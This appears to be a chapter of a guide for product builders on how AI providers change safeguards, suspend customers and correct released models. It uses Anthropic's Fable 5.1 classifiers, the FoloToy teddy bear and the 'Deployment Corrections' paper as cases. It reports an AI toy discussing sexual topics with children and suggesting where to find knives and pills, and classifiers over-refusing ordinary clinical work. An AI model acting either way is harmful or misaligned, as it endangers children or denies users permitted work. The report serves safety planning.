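The next update came with Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the new cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives. Part of the drop came from a policy change that allowed searches for software vulnerabilities, but not the writing of exploits. Anthropic also describes the change as around 60% fewer interventions per session for Claude Code users, but that is a different measure because interventions include correct blocks.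 Builders can't tell from either figure how much better the classifier has become at separating attacks from ordinary work.

Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users already wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

Anthropic changed its data terms in the same release. Eligible business customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 without the 30-day storage rule while Anthropic prepared a system that keeps the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. If the notes company had rejected Fable in June because of a storage promise it had made to a hospital, it would have had a reason to reconsider in September.

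### FoloToy's teddy bear

Safeguards may also have to change because someone finds a fault in a finished product. On 13 November 2025, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published its tests of four AI toys in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). The group reported that some of the toys would talk in depth about sexually explicit topics and suggest where a child could find matches or knives.

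Kumma, a teddy bear sold by the Singapore company FoloToy, gave the worst results on sexual content. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reports that PIRG also tried Kumma with a model from the French developer Mistral, and the bear gave advice on finding knives, pills and matches. Changing the supplier alone would not have made the toy safe.

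OpenAI confirmed that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, in a press statement included in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys and promised a company-wide safety audit. It resumed sales after what it called a full week of review and testing, and the news agency AFP found Kumma on sale again in late November, according to Malay Mail (2025).

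It is unclear which model the bear used after that. AFP reported that FoloToy's website named Coze, a chatbot platform owned by ByteDance. But the portal where customers chose a model listed GPT-5.1, which Landymore took as a sign that OpenAI had restored access. OpenAI did not reply when he asked. In *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, Landymore reports that OpenAI later told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked, although FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1. FoloToy may have made a false claim, opened an account under another name or used one of OpenAI's open-weight models.

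Suspending an account does little to stop a company that can easily open another. When PIRG tested the sign-up process at five providers, only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build or whether it was for minors. The others asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. PIRG then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each.

In PIRG's 2026 tests, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even in longer chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Nobody outside FoloToy can tell how much the suspension contributed, because the company also faced bad publicity and reported upgrading its filters. Alilo announced a "rigorous and detailed review" after the 2025 tests, but its toy rabbit gave sexually explicit answers again in 2026. The filters on the rabbit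 and a toy panda became less reliable as conversations went on, so builders should test long conversations as well as single questions.

### What a provider can do about a dangerous flaw

*Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 paper by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, uses ideas from cybersecurity incident response to plan for a released model that turns out to be dangerous. Withdrawing the model is the most drastic option. The table adds examples and the likely effects on the notes company.

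| Correction | Example | Effect on the notes company |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict particular users | OpenAI suspends FoloToy | None, unless its own account is suspended |
| Limit how often customers can use the model | A cap on requests per hour | Drafts arrive late at busy times |
| Restrict an ability or feature | Anthropic's July classifier blocks a way of finding software flaws | More false positives, if clinical requests resemble the blocked ones |
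| Restrict a type of use | A temporary ban on chats with patients | The patient chat stops, but notes continue |
| Withdraw the model | Fable 5 on 12 June | No drafts until it switches models |

The provider should choose the narrowest correction that controls the risk. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria: how much more a jailbreak lets someone do than existing tools do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the June jailbreak would score low on the first criterion, and a targeted classifier would have been a more proportionate response than withdrawal.

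A provider that has to act before it can assess all four can block the affected requests and relax the block later. Anthropic could not do this in June because the order restricted people by nationality, regardless of what they asked. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality. Such controls might have let Anthropic keep serving some customers.

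O'Brien, Ee and Williams recommend that developers keep control over access to their models, set up teams to plan these corrections, and establish with downstream users that developers may make them. Builders can use the last step to negotiate. The notes company can accept that the provider may cut off access in an emergency, but ask for a named contact and a refund.

### Why open weights need more work before release

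These corrections only work if the developer controls access to the model, so *Deployment Corrections* does not cover open models. A developer that finds a flaw in published weights can remove its own download page and ask hosting sites to remove their copies, but copies already downloaded keep working. If the June directive had concerned an open-weight model, a copy on a hospital's computer would have kept working after the developer switched off its own service.

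The developer therefore has to do the work before release. It should test the model in the form an attacker could have, with no outside filters and with its refusals removed by fine-tuning. If the model is too dangerous in that form, the developer should not publish the weights, even if the official version behaves well.

The developer can also offer the model as a hosted service for several months before publishing the weights. During that time, the developer can still correct faults that customers report, such as details missing from summaries of long transcripts. The delay is less effective against misuse, since an attacker can wait for the weights. Before publishing, the developer should set up a mailing list for security warnings and give each version a clear identifier, so that builders can tell whether a warning applies to the version they use.

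Open weights have an advantage for builders: nobody else can change or withdraw the copy they run. The notes company could keep the model and every filter exactly as it tested them, but it would then have to watch for warnings and install corrections itself.

### A procedure for both sides

| Step | Provider | Product builder |
|---|---|---|
| Give notice | Announces planned changes early and emergency ones as they happen | Gives someone the job of reading the notices |
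| Show fallbacks | Names the model that answered and the reason for the switch | Records both with each draft |
| Run regression tests | Tests harmless requests from affected fields before a change | Repeats its own tests daily and after each notice |
| Release in stages | Starts with a small share of traffic or with new accounts | Tries each new version at one clinic first |
| Keep a second supplier | Lets customers export their data and settings | Tests a backup model and arranges permission to use it |
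| Handle incidents | Staffs a contact point day and night | Names someone who can switch models or suspend a feature |
| Hear appeals | Reviews disputed blocks and suspensions | Sends examples, request numbers and test results |

Advance notice of a new safeguard can help attackers. If a provider announces on Monday that it will close a loophole on Friday, attackers have four days to use it. Once the fix is in place, the provider can still tell customers which subjects it affects and roughly how many more refusals to expect. A looser filter or a new fallback model seldom needs secrecy, so two weeks' notice seems reasonable. Providers can announce planned retirements much earlier. For example, Anthropic will not retire Fable 5 before 9 June 2027, according to its *Claude Fable 5*.

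Anthropic introduced one of its September changes in stages. New API accounts could no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation if they kept the record of Claude's thinking, because people were using this method to copy the model's abilities. Existing accounts would get the restriction only with later models, and Anthropic published advice for developers who would need to adjust their software.

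#### Reading the signals

Each refusal from Anthropic's API has a field for the category that triggered it. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* warns that the model refuses materially more often than earlier Claude models, and tells customers to handle refusals as a "primary response path". Software that treats refusals as rare errors is likely to fail.

Fallbacks are harder to count. When one model takes over from another, the response contains a marker at the point of the switch. For about an hour afterwards, the service may send requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model, and those responses have no marker because no model has refused. The notes company should therefore check the model name in every response.

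The company should also choose its own fallback model. A builder can let Anthropic pick the model for each category, but Anthropic may change its recommendations. If the company names a model it has already tested, the fallback won't change unexpectedly. The company also needs enough capacity on that model, because if the model is overloaded, the doctor gets a refusal.

Anthropic's sample responses do not include a version number for the filters. Adding one would take little work and would let builders match a sudden rise in refusals to a particular update.

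#### Running regression tests

A regression test repeats an earlier test to check that something still works. Software companies normally run these tests when they change their own code. A product builder that uses a hosted model should also run them on a schedule, because the provider may change its filters without notice.

Here too, infectious-disease clinics need more than their share of the test notes. Suppose an update starts to block 10% of infectious-disease notes at random. The chance that *n* test notes from that specialty include at least one blocked note is

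1 − 0.9ⁿ.

If the company picks 300 test notes in proportion to its traffic, about nine will come from infectious-disease clinics, and the chance is only 61%. With 50 notes from those clinics, the chance is 99.5%. At about 8 cents a draft, running those 50 notes costs $4 a day.

The company should compare individual notes as well as totals. If the filter blocks three notes on Monday and three different ones on Tuesday, the refusal rate stays the same even though the filter may have changed. The daily set should also include harmful requests, so that the company can tell when a provider has loosened a filter the product relied on. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), can run the same tests with or without fallback models, which helps distinguish an increase in refusals from worse fallback answers.

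#### Keeping a second supplier

Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days. A hospital group that writes 10,000 notes a day would have needed another way to draft roughly 190,000 notes. A second Claude model would have been enough, since the order did not affect the others. But a second Claude model would not help a company whose whole account had been suspended, as FoloToy's was. The notes company therefore needs a backup from another supplier or an open-weight model it can run itself.

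The backup needs regular use, or its instructions will fall out of date. The company could run the daily test set through it and hold a practice switch twice a year. Hospitals should approve the second supplier in advance to avoid negotiating over patient data during an outage.

A suspension is also less effective when the builder has a second supplier. Kumma's customers could choose between several companies' models, so the toy could still talk after losing one supplier. A provider that suspends a builder for endangering children should consider warning other providers, where the law allows it.

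#### Appealing against a block or suspension

If a builder rewords a request for an explanation and it still triggers the reasoning classifier, Anthropic asks them to contact support with the request's ID. Contacting support may be quick enough when a single note is affected, but not when a clinic has lost half its drafts. In June, Anthropic announced a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Hospitals need an equally fast way to report harmful false positives, in addition to any incident reports the law requires.

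A suspended builder needs to know which rule it broke and what evidence would restore its access. The provider could open a test account with no real users where the builder can show that its fix works. Someone who was not involved in the suspension could then review the results for the provider. For a children's toy, the results should cover long conversations and include tests by an outside group. The provider should then say publicly whether it has restored access, so that parents don't have to guess from a menu on the toymaker's website.
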